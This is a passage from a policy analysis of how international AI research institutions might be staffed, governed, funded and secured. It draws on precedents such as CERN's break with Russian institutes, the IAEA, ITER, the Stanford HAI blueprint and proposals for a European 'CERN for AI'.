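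The IAEA inspects nuclear sites and advises governments on nuclear power. Its statute requires it to keep its permanent staff to a minimum, so it often borrows specialists. A government pays for the post of a "cost-free expert", so the agency pays little or nothing. The agency describes the job and can turn a candidate down, but a government is more likely to pay for work it cares about. Unlike CERN's staff, the agency's staff routinely handle secrets, and the statute forbids them to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn through their work.

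Experts on loan to a treaty organisation can also serve their own employer's interests. Olena Lapenko of the Ukrainian think tank DiXi Group argues, in European Pravda's *Почему РФ сохраняет сотрудничество с европейцами в ядерной сфере* (2026), that Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, has a conflict of interest when it joins IAEA missions to assess other countries' plans for nuclear power. It takes part as an independent expert while trying to sell those countries its own technology. Lapenko is a wartime critic of Russia, but any exporter of reactors would have the conflict she describes.

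In the 1990s, governments lent the UN Special Commission most of its weapons inspectors for Iraq and went on paying them. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. That December, the Security Council replaced the commission with a body whose staff had to be international civil servants. The UN had by then learned that a formal duty of independence is weak protection when a government pays the inspectors and has a strong reason to want the information the inspections can provide.

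The European Commission, the EU's executive, takes "seconded national experts", usually from ministries and regulators in member states. The home employer keeps paying the salary, and the Commission adds an allowance. A posting normally lasts up to two years and can be renewed up to a total of four. While posted, experts must act only in the Commission's interest and take no instructions from home. They assist Commission officials and normally can't manage a unit or commit the Commission to anything on their own.

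The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models, also uses national experts. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to ask a developer for access to a model, including its source code. A French official on secondment might see confidential details of an American model and then return to a ministry that wants Mistral, a French competitor, to succeed. Even if officials behave properly, an office that borrows staff has to decide which files each of them can open, and the answer may depend on where they came from.

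### CERN's break with Russia

Russia was not a member of CERN, but scientists from Russian institutes took part under cooperation agreements that went back to a Soviet one of 1967, according to World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow*. The latest agreement, from 2019, ran for five years and would renew automatically unless one side gave six months' notice. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, CERN (2022) declared in a June resolution that it intended to let the agreement end. The Council confirmed this in December 2023, and Russia's foreign ministry called the decision politically motivated.

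About 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked at CERN before the invasion of Ukraine, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). Several hundred of them belonged to the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) near Moscow, which had its own agreement with CERN. In September 2024 a CERN spokesman told AFP that fewer than 500 people would have to stop work, The Moscow Times' *Some 500 Scientists to Be Impacted* (2024) reported. On the last day, 30 November, Euromaidan Press' *CERN severs Russian science ties, three years after Ukraine invasion* (2024) put the number at nearly 350. Some had already moved to institutes elsewhere.

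CERN did not employ the people from Russian institutes, so it did not need to dismiss them. It had stopped giving new contracts to people from these institutes in March 2022, and it refused to extend existing ones past the end of the agreement. The remaining contracts ended automatically on 30 November. Under CERN's *Contract termination procedure*, a person's access card stops working when the contract ends, whatever date is printed on it.

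The decision was based on scientists' employers rather than their nationality. CERN (2023) promised to continue working with scientists of Russian or Belarusian nationality who had another affiliation, so a Russian physicist at a German university could stay. About 90 people kept their places by finding posts at institutes in Europe or the United States. CERN's director for research, Joachim Mnich, told Physics Today that the laboratory had given priority to people essential to running the accelerator or the experiments. It also helped those who could not safely go home, including some who had signed statements against the Russian government.

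JINR was the larger exception. It is a treaty organisation like CERN, with 16 member countries, though Russia provides nearly 80% of its budget and 93% of its employees. Borys Grynyov, who represents Ukraine on CERN's Council, objected that some of its research had military uses. Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia* reports that in June 2024 the Council failed to reach the two-thirds majority needed to exclude the institute. Only Hungary clearly opposed exclusion, but many countries abstained, which had the same effect as voting against exclusion. CERN's agreement with JINR now runs until 27 January 2030, according to CERN's *FAQ for those affiliated to JINR*. JINR's scientists can extend their existing contracts, but CERN won't issue new ones.

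Accounts differ on how many people had to leave their homes. Physics Today reported that many of the Russians had been based at CERN for years and would lose their visas, but Swissinfo reported that very few of those affected lived in Geneva. Most users of any nationality visit briefly and do much of their analysis elsewhere, which may explain the difference. About 100 doctoral students also had to leave, and CERN let them keep access to its data for a year to finish their theses.

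CERN and its partners had to replace 2.3 million Swiss francs a year for running the experiments and cover equipment worth 50 million francs that Russia had planned to contribute to upgrades. Russian scientists had helped to build and operate one of the two main detectors, according to *Banished from CERN, Russian physicists regroup and look to China for collaboration* (2025). Colleagues spent the notice period learning to do the Russians' jobs. The Council had announced its intention 29 months before the agreement ended, which was far more notice than some of NIST's guests had in early 2026.

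ITER never removed Russia. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) explains that ITER's rules contain no way to expel a member. Russia still contributes 9.1% of the project while under EU sanctions. It also supplies parts that would be hard to replace quickly, and Euronews lists gyrotrons, which heat the plasma, and a large magnet coil that shapes it. Lapenko thinks CERN's example shows that ITER's governments have the legal means to act but lack the will. That is only partly convincing, because CERN could wait for an agreement with a non-member to expire, whereas ITER has no such date. It is harder to answer her other complaint, that ITER's immunities weaken the enforcement of sanctions while Russian institutes gain access to advanced technology, some of it with possible military uses.

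### What carries over to AI

Advocates of an international AI laboratory often point to CERN, whose staffing system offers a tested way to bring many countries into one project. Two parts of that system don't depend on the subject of the research. A new body could hire a few hundred people itself and let governments and universities pay for many more. It could also write agreements that expire every five years, so that it could exclude a partner without a dispute over the founding treaty.

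CERN's openness is much weaker evidence that an international frontier AI laboratory would be safe. Article 2 of the CERN Convention, in the copy held by the British foreign ministry (FCDO, 1960), bars CERN from work for military requirements and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. A physicist who takes unpublished data home might help a rival group publish first. CERN has no secret comparable to model weights, so it could safely give departing students another year of access to its data, whereas a frontier laboratory couldn't let staff from an excluded country keep the weights even briefly.

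CERN's rule about employers would also work badly at a laboratory with real secrets. CERN wanted to end its ties with Russian state institutions, and a scientist who moved to a German university had cut hers. But a new employer does much less to reduce the risk that she might pass on secrets. She still has the same knowledge, and perhaps the same relatives in Moscow whom an intelligence service could threaten. American export law uses citizenship instead, which would exclude many trustworthy people and miss a disloyal American. A laboratory with secrets would probably have to vet individuals, as the IAEA and national laboratories do for sensitive posts.

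The IAEA is a closer precedent for safety evaluation than CERN is. Its inspectors handle information that governments and companies want to keep secret, as would a visiting team testing a developer's model. The IAEA is less useful as a precedent for building models, because inspectors mostly check material that belongs to others, whereas the staff of a frontier laboratory would create the secret information and work with it every day.

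Speed would also matter more. CERN's Council could take almost two and a half years to end an agreement because the delay posed no serious danger. The director of an AI laboratory would need the power to suspend a person's access within minutes, with the member states voting afterwards on whether to restore it. They would have to agree to this power before anyone was under suspicion, since a government is unlikely to support it once its own scientists are suspected.

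In-kind contributions would make it even harder to exclude a member. If one member supplied a large share of the chips, or housed them in its own data centre, the others might keep it in because they depended on its hardware, as ITER depends on Russia's magnets. They would also have to trust that member with whatever ran on those machines. Seconded scientists are easier to replace than a data centre, so a laboratory that expected trouble between its members would do better to accept staff as in-kind contributions and ask for the computing budget in cash.

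The host country would have its own objection to the usual immunities. If a frontier laboratory were on American soil, counterintelligence officials would worry that police couldn't enter it without the director's permission. An employee who sold the model weights would probably have no personal immunity, because selling them isn't part of her official duties. But investigators might still need the organisation's consent to search her office or read its files. The other members would want this protection because it limits the host's access, so the negotiators would have to decide in advance when the director must give investigators access.

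## A jointly governed research institute open to foreign scientists

Most of an international frontier laboratory's security problems would come from the model weights it held. An institute that did research without trying to build the leading model would have much less worth stealing. It could publish most of its results, as CERN does, and host foreign scientists on roughly the terms a university offers. Its members would need to contribute millions of dollars a year instead of billions, and AI companies could work with it without helping a competitor.

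Companies also have little reason to pay for research that helps their rivals as much as themselves. In a 2024 essay for Chatham House, a London think tank, Elliot Jones gives the examples of tests of model robustness, auditing tools, and datasets for measuring harmful bias. If ten governments each develop their own test for the same danger, they pay for the work ten times and may disagree about whose result to trust. In *Prioritizing International AI Research*, Frazier compares local, national and international bodies and concludes that an international one is best suited to research on AI's risks.

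International teams may also do better research, but the evidence is correlational. Stanford HAI cites an analysis by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology of papers published between 2010 and 2019 in ten economies, counting the European Union as one. Papers with authors from more than one country were more likely to be highly cited, and those with authors from four or more countries were the most likely to be. Strong research groups find foreign partners more easily, however, so the collaboration may not have caused the citations.

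*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that the bottleneck is enforcement, not research, so a centre without powers over developers wouldn't change their incentives. This is a good argument against setting up a research institute instead of regulating, but it is less convincing against an institute that supplies regulators with tests, because nobody can enforce a limit on a capability they don't know how to measure.

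### The Stanford blueprint

In May 2022, Stanford HAI published a detailed plan for the Multilateral AI Research Institute that NSCAI, the congressional advisory commission, had recommended a year earlier. Christie Lawrence, a co-author, had worked on the recommendation. The institute would have a laboratory at an American research university, where scientists from member countries would do basic and applied AI research and study how to govern the technology. It would also run workshops, fellowships and short residencies for people whose employers can't spare them for a year. Others could take part remotely.

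Stanford HAI proposed basing the institute at a university because universities already have buildings, administrators and researchers in many subjects, which a new organisation could take years to acquire. The university would hire the permanent staff and manage visits and exchanges. NSF would be the main American sponsor, through a cooperative agreement, and would work with the State Department and the White House science office to bring in other governments. The United States would pay the start-up costs, and the members would share the funding after that. Researchers would at first rent computing from commercial cloud companies, and the institute could later build its own secure machines.

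Before the institute opened, the founding governments would negotiate an agreement on its membership, budget, research security, intellectual property, privacy and data sharing. If a Japanese team and a Canadian team wanted to train a diagnostic model on hospital records from both countries today, their lawyers would have to settle who may see the records, where the teams may store them and who owns the model. Under the founding agreement, they would start from default terms that both governments had already accepted. The security terms would draw on the guidance for NSPM-33, the US presidential memorandum on research security, and would include training and a commitment to use approved computers. Researchers would still have to disclose their other positions, and some would go through background checks that depended on their project.

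The United States would choose the founding members. Stanford HAI advised starting with a few close partners, since a large group would negotiate more slowly, and choosing them for their commitment to the institute rather than their usefulness to a particular project. It mentioned, but did not formally recommend, nine countries that already had suitable ties with the United States: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

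Members would contribute according to their resources, in money or in kind. Stanford HAI gives no formula, but a simple one would use national income. If the institute cost $24 million a year, a country with a tenth of the members' combined income would owe $2.4 million. It might send eight researchers, valued at $200,000 each, and pay the remaining $800,000 in cash. If every member did the same, the institute would have $16 million in researchers and only $8 million in cash for computers, buildings and its own staff. The founding agreement would therefore need to set a minimum cash share. Stanford HAI does not specify one, but it does suggest an endowment to make the funding steadier.

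A governing body with representatives from each member would set the institute's strategy and broad research priorities, and decide whether to admit new members. It would not choose individual projects or review their results, which would stop a government from steering money to its own universities or suppressing an unwelcome finding. An independent academic committee would pick the best proposals from an open competition. A government could therefore pay for years while its scientists won little funding, which its finance ministry might not tolerate for long.

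The institute would be jointly governed, but the United States would have more control than the other members. Stanford HAI recommended that the United States appoint the chair, at least at first, because the United States would pay to set up the institute. It would also have chosen the university and the founding members before anyone else could vote.

### Unclassified work and the option of an FFRDC

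Stanford HAI expected most of the research to be unclassified and thought this would help the institute more than hurt it. The members would be unable to work together on some sensitive questions, but the institute could recruit the best scientists from any member country without waiting for American security clearances, which many foreigners could not get. Unclassified work also suited NSF, whose research centres have more experience with fundamental research than with technology for government operations.

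That reasoning is still sound for research the institute means to publish. It applies to less AI safety work than it did in 2022, because companies now ask government testers to examine unreleased models. These tests are confidential, so an institute that does only unclassified work could still need export licences for some of its foreign staff.

Once the institute had matured, the United States could consider turning it into a federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC), the form that most Energy Department laboratories take. This could provide stable money for large projects, since agencies typically support these centres in five-year periods. In fiscal 2020, FFRDCs performed $15.4 billion of research, about a tenth of all federal research and development. Stanford HAI advised against starting this way because the purchasing rules would slow the launch and such centres can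 be poor at short projects in a fast-moving field.

Converting the institute into an FFRDC would also be hard to reconcile with joint governance. An FFRDC's main client is always the US government, and Stanford HAI acknowledged that this can raise doubts about the center's independence. A partner that had helped found an international institute and funded it for several years might end up supporting an American government laboratory.

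Stanford HAI acknowledged that it had little evidence for any of these models. It found a "dearth of detailed information", with few systematic or quantitative studies of what such institutions had achieved, so it relied on their own descriptions and annual reports, along with budget requests and calls for proposals. The National AI Research Institutes, its closest model, were too new to compare their costs and benefits. The case for a cooperative agreement therefore rests mostly on how quickly and flexibly an agency can set one up, and much less on evidence that the resulting institute does good research.

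### What Congress did

NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table* lists a modest $12.15 million a year for the institute from fiscal 2022 to fiscal 2027: $10 million for research and staff, $2 million for infrastructure and $150,000 for administration. A separate entry lists $11.3 million for a secure computing cloud that allied researchers could share. Congress does not appear to have authorised or funded the institute, and the last fiscal year in the request has already begun.

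Congress has funded smaller international programmes. According to Stanford HAI, the defence authorisation act for 2022 provided $6 million for cybersecurity grants through two of the US-Israel foundations. In 2024 Congress considered a Senate bill with a section on supporting bilateral and multilateral AI research, which could have given the institute a legal basis. A committee struck out the original text, and Congress never passed the bill. The *International Artificial Intelligence Research Partnership Act of 2024*, which also failed to pass, would have helped American cities form research partnerships with foreign ones.

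The domestic programme did much better. A section of the U.S. Code on *National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes* allows NSF and other agencies to fund such institutes whenever Congress provides the money. *NSF invests $100 million in new U.S. AI research institutes* (Buntz, 2025) reported in August 2025 that NSF, Capital One and Intel were investing in five of them and a central hub. NSF could probably start a small international version under the same law, with foreign governments lending staff, but it would have no dedicated budget and no clear mandate to negotiate a founding agreement.

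Tight budgets may be part of why the larger plan stalled. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, found that federal spending on AI research had levelled out at around $3.3 billion a year, and that NSF and other science agencies had received much less than Congress authorised in 2022. Legislators have also turned to national institutions. A bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in April 2026 would make CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, permanent in law. In June the House Science Committee (2026) had a draft for a National AI Research Resource, which would give American researchers shared access to computing.

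### The AI Safety Project and the CERN-like body

Stanford HAI proposed an institute for AI research in general. A year later, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written by eleven researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, proposed one devoted to safety. This institute was one of four bodies that the paper suggested governments, companies and civil society could create or build from existing organisations.

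| Body | Main work | Precedents | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Bring experts together to agree on AI's opportunities and risks | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Little existing research and a danger of political interference |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help states adopt them and perhaps check compliance | The International Civil Aviation Organization and the IAEA | Slow standard-setting and weak reasons for states to join |
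| Frontier AI Collaborative | Buy or develop advanced AI and give more countries access to it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance, and the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Spreading dangerous technology, and countries that lack the means to use it |
| AI Safety Project | Do technical research on making AI reliable and harder to misuse | CERN and ITER | Getting access to models and drawing researchers away from AI companies |

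Some of these bodies could support each other. For example, a state might accept safety rules from the Governance Organization in return for access to the Collaborative's models. The Safety Project could also take on the Commission's job of summarising the science. Ho and colleagues do not claim that theirs is the best way to divide the work.

The AI Safety Project would have large amounts of computing power, its own engineers, and access to advanced models through agreements with their developers. Ho and colleagues hoped that its prestige and equipment would attract excellent researchers who would not otherwise work on safety. They expected the American and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups to start it, and membership to widen later so that more countries would trust and use the results. The project would publish its safety findings and could license its commercially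 valuable inventions cheaply to member states, giving governments that cared little about safety another reason to join.

Jones described a similar body in his Chatham House essay in the collection *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance* (Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues, 2024). He was more concerned than Ho and colleagues with harms that technical tests can miss. A model may behave well in a laboratory and still cause injustice when a welfare office uses it, so he wanted people who study AI's social effects to be involved from the start. He also suggested that an intergovernmental organisation could compare models from several companies, which no single company could do. Adopting CERN's legal status and its rule of one vote per member would help protect the body from political pressure and from capture by large technology firms.

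CERN's Large Hadron Collider took more than 10,000 scientists and engineers about a decade to build. Jones expected the computers to be quicker to assemble because an institute can add chips and servers in stages, but he warned that the whole idea might prove "too expensive, too cumbersome, or simply unnecessary". Ho and colleagues were also unsure, mainly because of the last two difficulties in the table.

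### Access to companies' models

A researcher with deep access to a model could copy the weights, train an imitation on its answers, or learn enough about its design to help others reproduce it. Ho and colleagues therefore expected developers to be reluctant to grant access. They suggested limiting the project's membership and dividing information among its staff. They also pointed out that testers often don't need the weights, and that researchers who need them to study a model's internal workings may be able to use an older, less sensitive model.

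Anthropic and Google have since let Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) test new models, although it had no legal power to demand access. This is encouraging for an international body that wants to test models, but much less so for one that wants the newest models' weights.

Ho and colleagues had looked for ways to reassure reluctant companies. Their account fits AISI's loss of access in September 2026 less well, because that loss reportedly followed a request from the White House. Reassuring the companies would not have helped much if they were already willing to grant access but their government opposed it.

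Putting the institute in the United States would solve only part of this problem. It would be close to the developers and could work alongside American agencies. But an order like the Commerce Department's of June 2026 could exclude foreign staff from testing while their American colleagues on the same team continued. The members could ask for a standing licence for the institute's staff in the founding agreement, though the United States would probably want to vet each person in return.

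Jones thought that an international body would depend on companies' goodwill unless the law obliged them to share information, as it obliges aerospace companies to share safety information. AISI's experience supports him. Without such a law, an institute should probably work mostly on models whose developers have published the weights. Its foreign staff could study these in depth without anyone's permission, and a small vetted team could handle the confidential tests. This would create two classes of scientist, but it would prevent a dispute over one unreleased model from stopping the rest of the research.

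### Drawing researchers away from the companies

Ho and colleagues also worried that a successful project would take safety researchers away from the companies that most need them. People who work beside the developers learn how a model was made and can raise a problem before its release. Jones shared this concern and added that researchers might not want to join a public body that saw the best models later than everyone else.

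So far, AISI has been able to recruit such people, some from the leading companies. These are only a few cases, and they do not show whether the companies' own safety work suffered. AISI's staff do stay in regular contact with developers, because they report to them the weaknesses they find.

The pay gap makes a mass departure from AI companies' safety teams unlikely. In *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, the Federation of American Scientists reports that new PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the federal pay cap, and senior researchers at least five times the cap. It also finds that many senior people are looking for university posts, despite much lower salaries, because they want more freedom in their research. An institute at a university could offer that freedom and would not have to follow federal pay scales, but it would still be more likely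 to struggle to hire enough good people than to empty the companies' safety teams.

Ho and colleagues proposed dual appointments, which would let researchers work for the project without leaving their companies. The researchers would keep their access to the models, but they might have to judge their other employer's product. Evaluators paid by an outside body and embedded in a company would have similar access with less conflict of interest. Dual appointments seem safer for research on general methods than for deciding whether a particular model is dangerous.

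### What the budget could buy

The US AI institutes that Stanford HAI used as a model each received up to $4 million a year. NSF's 2025 awards totaled $100 million, which is at most $20 million for each of five institutes, or the same $4 million a year if the awards last five years as the earlier ones did. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that creating an industry-scale model costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. An institute with $4 million a year would need its entire budget for 50 years to pay for one $200 million model.

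A body trying to keep up with the leading companies would need far more money, because it would have to buy computers, hire staff and train one model after another. The International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI*, a European proposal with trustworthy AI as its core mission, calls for €30 billion to €35 billion over three years. That is more than 2,000 times what one of the American institutes gets per year.

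| Organisation | Budget | What it could probably do |
|---|---|---|
| One US AI institute | Up to $4 million a year | Study published models and train small ones |
| The institute NSCAI requested, with its shared cloud | About $23 million a year, if the two requests do not overlap | Run a few larger research programmes and test many models |
| Small version of the National AI Laboratory | A few tens of millions of dollars a year | Employ dozens of people on the most urgent evaluations |
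| Full version of the National AI Laboratory | Perhaps $130 million a year, judging by a similar centre | Evaluate models regularly and lead work on standards |
| The European "CERN for AI" | €30–35 billion over three years | Try to compete with the leading developers |

Testing a model that someone else has trained costs much less than training one, but the Federation of American Scientists still expects serious evaluation work to need millions of dollars of computing a year. That could use up the whole budget of a $4 million institute, leaving nothing for salaries. An institute on the scale that NSCAI requested could afford to develop tests, look for ways around a model's safeguards, study the internal workings of published models, and train small models to see how dangerous behavior develops.

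The institute could not easily study problems that appear only while a company is training a very large model, or check whether a fix that works on a small model also works on a large one. It would have to wait for the company to share its results or for the cost to fall. Ho and colleagues cite estimates from 2022 and 2023 that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, the institute could match a $100 million model for about $1 million after four years. The estimates come partly from image recognition and may not hold for today's models. Even if they do, four years is too long a delay for an institute meant to warn governments about new dangers.

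### A national laboratory instead

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposes giving the Commerce Department its own federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC), called the National AI Laboratory. Its staff would study how to measure AI systems, develop methods for international standards, look for security risks in American and foreign models, and advise on export controls. They would work closely with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and could publish research and earn more than civil servants. Recent FFRDCs have taken about 18 months to set up after the first announcement, and the Federation suggests Commerce could start with a smaller prototype.

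For the United States, this has clear advantages over an international institute. Nobody would have to negotiate a founding agreement or agree on shared priorities, and one department would be responsible for the results. But some of the work would be hard to open to foreigners. Staff might need clearances to test whether a model could leak secrets, and foreign scientists could hardly help decide which American technology their own countries may buy.

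The laboratory would also be less able to persuade other countries to accept its tests. The Federation wants it to produce the methods behind international standards, but governments may accept a test they helped design more readily than one from an American laboratory that also promotes American exports. They could still ask to send scientists under a CRADA if Commerce allowed it, but those scientists would only be guests.

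## A frontier laboratory shared by mid-sized economies

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic gave the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO access to Mythos 5, a model that can find flaws in critical software before attackers do. The US Commerce Department barred foreign access ten days later, and Europe did not regain it until 1 July. *Access is Not Safety*, by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, points out that Europe's best cyber capability came from a private company, under licence from a foreign government that could withdraw it. A research institute like the one Stanford HAI proposed would not have helped, because it would have had no comparable model to offer.

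Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey want mid-sized economies to train frontier models together. The economic case is that training a model costs the same however many people use it, while the cost of running it grows with use. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a post on the OECD's AI website, compares training to writing a book and running the model to printing copies. Five countries that each train their own model pay for training five times and probably end up with five weaker models. If they train one model together, they share the largest cost, and each can run a copy on its own computers, where no foreign supplier can switch it off.

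### Dependency or weakness

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published seven months before the Mythos order, gives the fullest version of the political argument. It calls mid-sized economies "AI bridge powers". Its 29 authors include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

The case for a shared laboratory begins with a choice mid-sized economies face between two kinds of vulnerability. A country that adopts American or Chinese systems becomes dependent on the state that controls them, which could copy sensitive data, degrade or cut off the service, or keep the best versions for itself. Public services are especially exposed because citizens can't switch to another government the way a company can switch suppliers. A country that limits its use of foreign AI avoids this dependency but risks falling behind others in productivity,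 science and military power. The gap could widen quickly if AI systems begin to speed up their own development.

Abecassis and colleagues then compare four ways for a country to get frontier AI.

| Strategy | Does it keep up with the frontier? | Does it protect sovereignty? | Is it affordable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import closed models | Partly: several months behind, and the supplier can restrict access | No: the supplier can deny service or change the licence | Yes: cheap at first, with lasting dependency |
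| Adopt open models | No: more than six months behind, and the gap could grow | Partly: less foreign dependency, but still some | Yes: low direct cost |
| Back national champions | Partly: behind the frontier, with fragmented efforts | Partly: the companies may need foreign owners | No: each country duplicates the others' infrastructure |
| Form a multinational partnership | Yes, with pooled resources and well-chosen research | Yes: collective control and guaranteed access | Yes: shared costs and economies of scale |

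Each of the first three strategies fails at least one test, so the authors conclude that only a partnership is viable. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the table reflects the known faults of the first three strategies, which countries already follow, but shows what the partnership could achieve if it went well. The authors took the table from an earlier paper, the Public AI Network's *An Airbus for AI*, and added an assessment of the partnership. They also accept that keeping up with the frontier would probably take much more investment than governments have planned.

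Open models are the strongest alternative, because anyone can download them and run them at home. Abecassis and colleagues concede that they may be good enough for many commercial uses, and that some trail closed models by only three months in certain capabilities. But licences can restrict their use, as Meta's did for most military applications. Abecassis and colleagues also expected security agencies to press developers to stop releasing weights once the models became dangerous enough. That prediction now has some support. TRT Haber's *AB hızla sanayide yapay zekayı kullanmayı planlıyor* reports that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, cited a Chinese proposal of October 2026 to put export controls on model weights. If China adopts it, countries that rely on Chinese open models could keep the ones they have but might never get newer ones.

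Governments could also negotiate for better access to American models. In June 2026 the G7 discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected countries or companies access despite the US restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Negotiating access would be far cheaper than building a laboratory and could start much sooner, but participants would still depend on the US, since Washington would presumably decide whom to trust. Governments could pursue both approaches, and a country with a reasonable model of its own could negotiate better terms. Abecassis and colleagues similarly argue that a partnership need not dominate the frontier to be useful.

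Members of a partnership would still depend partly on the United States, because all four strategies rely in practice on American chips. But a chip embargo would hurt more slowly than a ban on a model. Chips already installed would keep working for about four years on average, while the June 2026 order ended access to Mythos at once.

### What the blueprint leaves open

Abecassis and colleagues leave most of the institution's design to its founding members. They suggest a few core facilities, fewer than the number of member countries. Members could contribute money, people, data or equipment, and appointed leaders would make decisions quickly under the members' oversight.

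The proposal does not specify a legal form. Its precedents include CERN, a treaty organisation, and Airbus, a company, and these two forms would lead to very different laboratories. A treaty organisation would give the staff more independence from their governments. A company could raise private money and match market salaries more easily, but its shareholders might care more about sales than about safety.

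The blueprint also has no voting rule. It suggests that licensing rights and access could depend on what each member contributes, but does not specify whether votes should. Suppose France wants to publish the weights of a new model and Canada thinks this too dangerous. The blueprint lists licensing, central deployment and open release as options, but offers no procedure for choosing between them.

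The blueprint aims to "call home" leading researchers with high salaries, a responsible mission and enough computing power. That could appeal to a French scientist at an American company, but it is less clear what the laboratory would offer an American colleague she wants to bring with her. The blueprint does not settle who would employ the staff, who would vet them, or whether citizens of non-member countries could work with the model weights.

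### The Centre for Future Generations' design

*Building CERN for AI*, published in early 2025 by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, gives the most detailed answers to these questions. It builds on the €30–35 billion proposal that the think tank issued in 2024 under its earlier name, the International Center for Future Generations.

The laboratory would be a Joint Undertaking, a body the EU can set up under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union to run research with companies and other partners. The Good Lobby compared six existing legal models at the Centre's request, including those of CERN and the European Research Council, and found this one the best fit. A Joint Undertaking can accept money from the EU, governments and companies. It can also sell what it develops, share the profits among its members and set its own salaries. EuroHPC, the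 Joint Undertaking for European supercomputing, was operating ten months after the EU proposed it, whereas a new treaty organisation could take years.

This faster approach would disadvantage countries outside the EU. They could vote on the laboratory's board, but the EU would write its founding regulation and could later amend it without them.

The Centre wants the laboratory to manage research like ARPA (now DARPA), the US defence research agency that created the forerunner of the internet. The laboratory would hire programme directors, each with a hard problem to solve, and let them award grants and choose partners with little interference. A new director would spend three months refining a plan and defending it to the laboratory's leaders and outside experts. An approved programme would run for five to seven years, with reviews at agreed points. The Centre would consider this system successful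 even if only about a tenth of the programmes met their goals. At least a quarter of the laboratory's spending on staff and computing would go to basic research on making AI reliable.

ARPA mostly pays people who work elsewhere, which suits open research but not the training of a large secret model. The Centre therefore adds a second track, in which teams employed by the laboratory would train the largest models and handle research that could have military or criminal uses, often in secure buildings. Partner universities and companies would do most of the open work.

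A governing board of national political representatives would set strategy and approve safety and security rules, but leave daily decisions to management. Companies could advise but not vote. The Centre chose political representatives over scientists because it expects governments to try to influence the laboratory anyway, and prefers that they do so openly. Major decisions could require supermajorities of both the full members and the founders, though the Centre leaves the threshold to negotiation. The board could suspend a member's vote, restrict its access to technology or expel it, which ITER's members cannot do to Russia.

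#### One talent hub and up to five compute hubs

The 2024 report would put the core research staff in one city and the chips on one to five large campuses elsewhere. Researchers learn from colleagues nearby, and Europe has too few top researchers to divide among many sites. The chips also have to exchange data at high speed during training, so spreading them across every member country would waste much of their computing power. The research site needs good transport and a city where foreigners want to live, while the chip campuses mainly need land, electricity and fast connections.

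Every government will want a hub, but most won't get one. The Centre proposes spreading the open research programmes across the member countries, so that those without a hub still receive money and jobs. Newer methods of distributed training might allow more compute sites. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey say that these methods have improved rapidly since 2023, but that nobody has yet demonstrated the most attractive ones at the scale of the largest models.

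#### Members from outside the EU

In 2024 the think tank expected to start with a European project and perhaps admit other countries later. By 2025 it wanted Britain, Switzerland and Canada as founding members alongside EU and European Economic Area countries. All three have strong AI research and could contribute substantial funding. Admitting them at the start would also show later applicants that the entry rules worked.

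The laboratory would have two classes of membership. Full members would vote and have access to the most sensitive models. Partial members would pay less and take part only in less sensitive work, such as basic research that the laboratory intended to publish. Both would have to meet conditions, possibly including standards on democracy and the rule of law, with stricter conditions for full members. A partner such as India could therefore join the open research without the other members having to agree on whether to trust it with model weights.

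Security would follow the same division. The 2024 report uses a five-level scale from RAND, an American research organisation, in which level 1 stops amateurs and level 5 could plausibly stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Most research would need only level 1 or 2. Work on dangerous models would start at level 3 or 4, with tight limits on who could reach the weights, occasional integrity tests for staff and a programme to detect insiders who might leak. Governments that wanted the results would also have to meet strict cybersecurity standards. Level 4 is not enough against a major power that makes the laboratory a top target, and according to the report, the laboratory might later need level 5.

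#### Sharing the benefits

Members would share income through a shareholder system that gave smaller countries a good deal while still rewarding larger contributions. The Centre does not give a formula. The laboratory would publish the weights of safer models for anyone to use and license the weights of riskier models to approved companies. It would keep the most dangerous models on its own machines and let customers use them remotely.

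This order is sensible, but the laboratory could not reverse a decision to publish. Licensing would create a different problem, because every company that received the weights would have to protect them as well as the laboratory did.

### How staff from outside the EU would join

The Centre warns against copying EuroHPC's hiring practices. EuroHPC imposed nationality requirements and restrictive employment conditions that its legal form did not require. The EU's auditors found that by 2023 EuroHPC had only 36 staff and had struggled to recruit specialists. By comparison, the 2024 budget for a CERN for AI assumes 3,000 staff.

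An EU citizen, such as a German engineer, could take a job at a talent hub in the Netherlands without a work permit, under the EU's free-movement rules. A Canadian engineer with the same contract and salary would need permission from the Dutch authorities to live there, even though Canada was a member of the laboratory, unless the founding rules gave staff a special status like CERN's. EU law already provides a permit for researchers from non-EU countries who have an agreement with a recognised research organisation. This permit would probably cover much of the scientific staff. Once admitted, the Canadian engineer could visit a compute hub in another participating Schengen country without border checks, but could not take a second job there on that basis.

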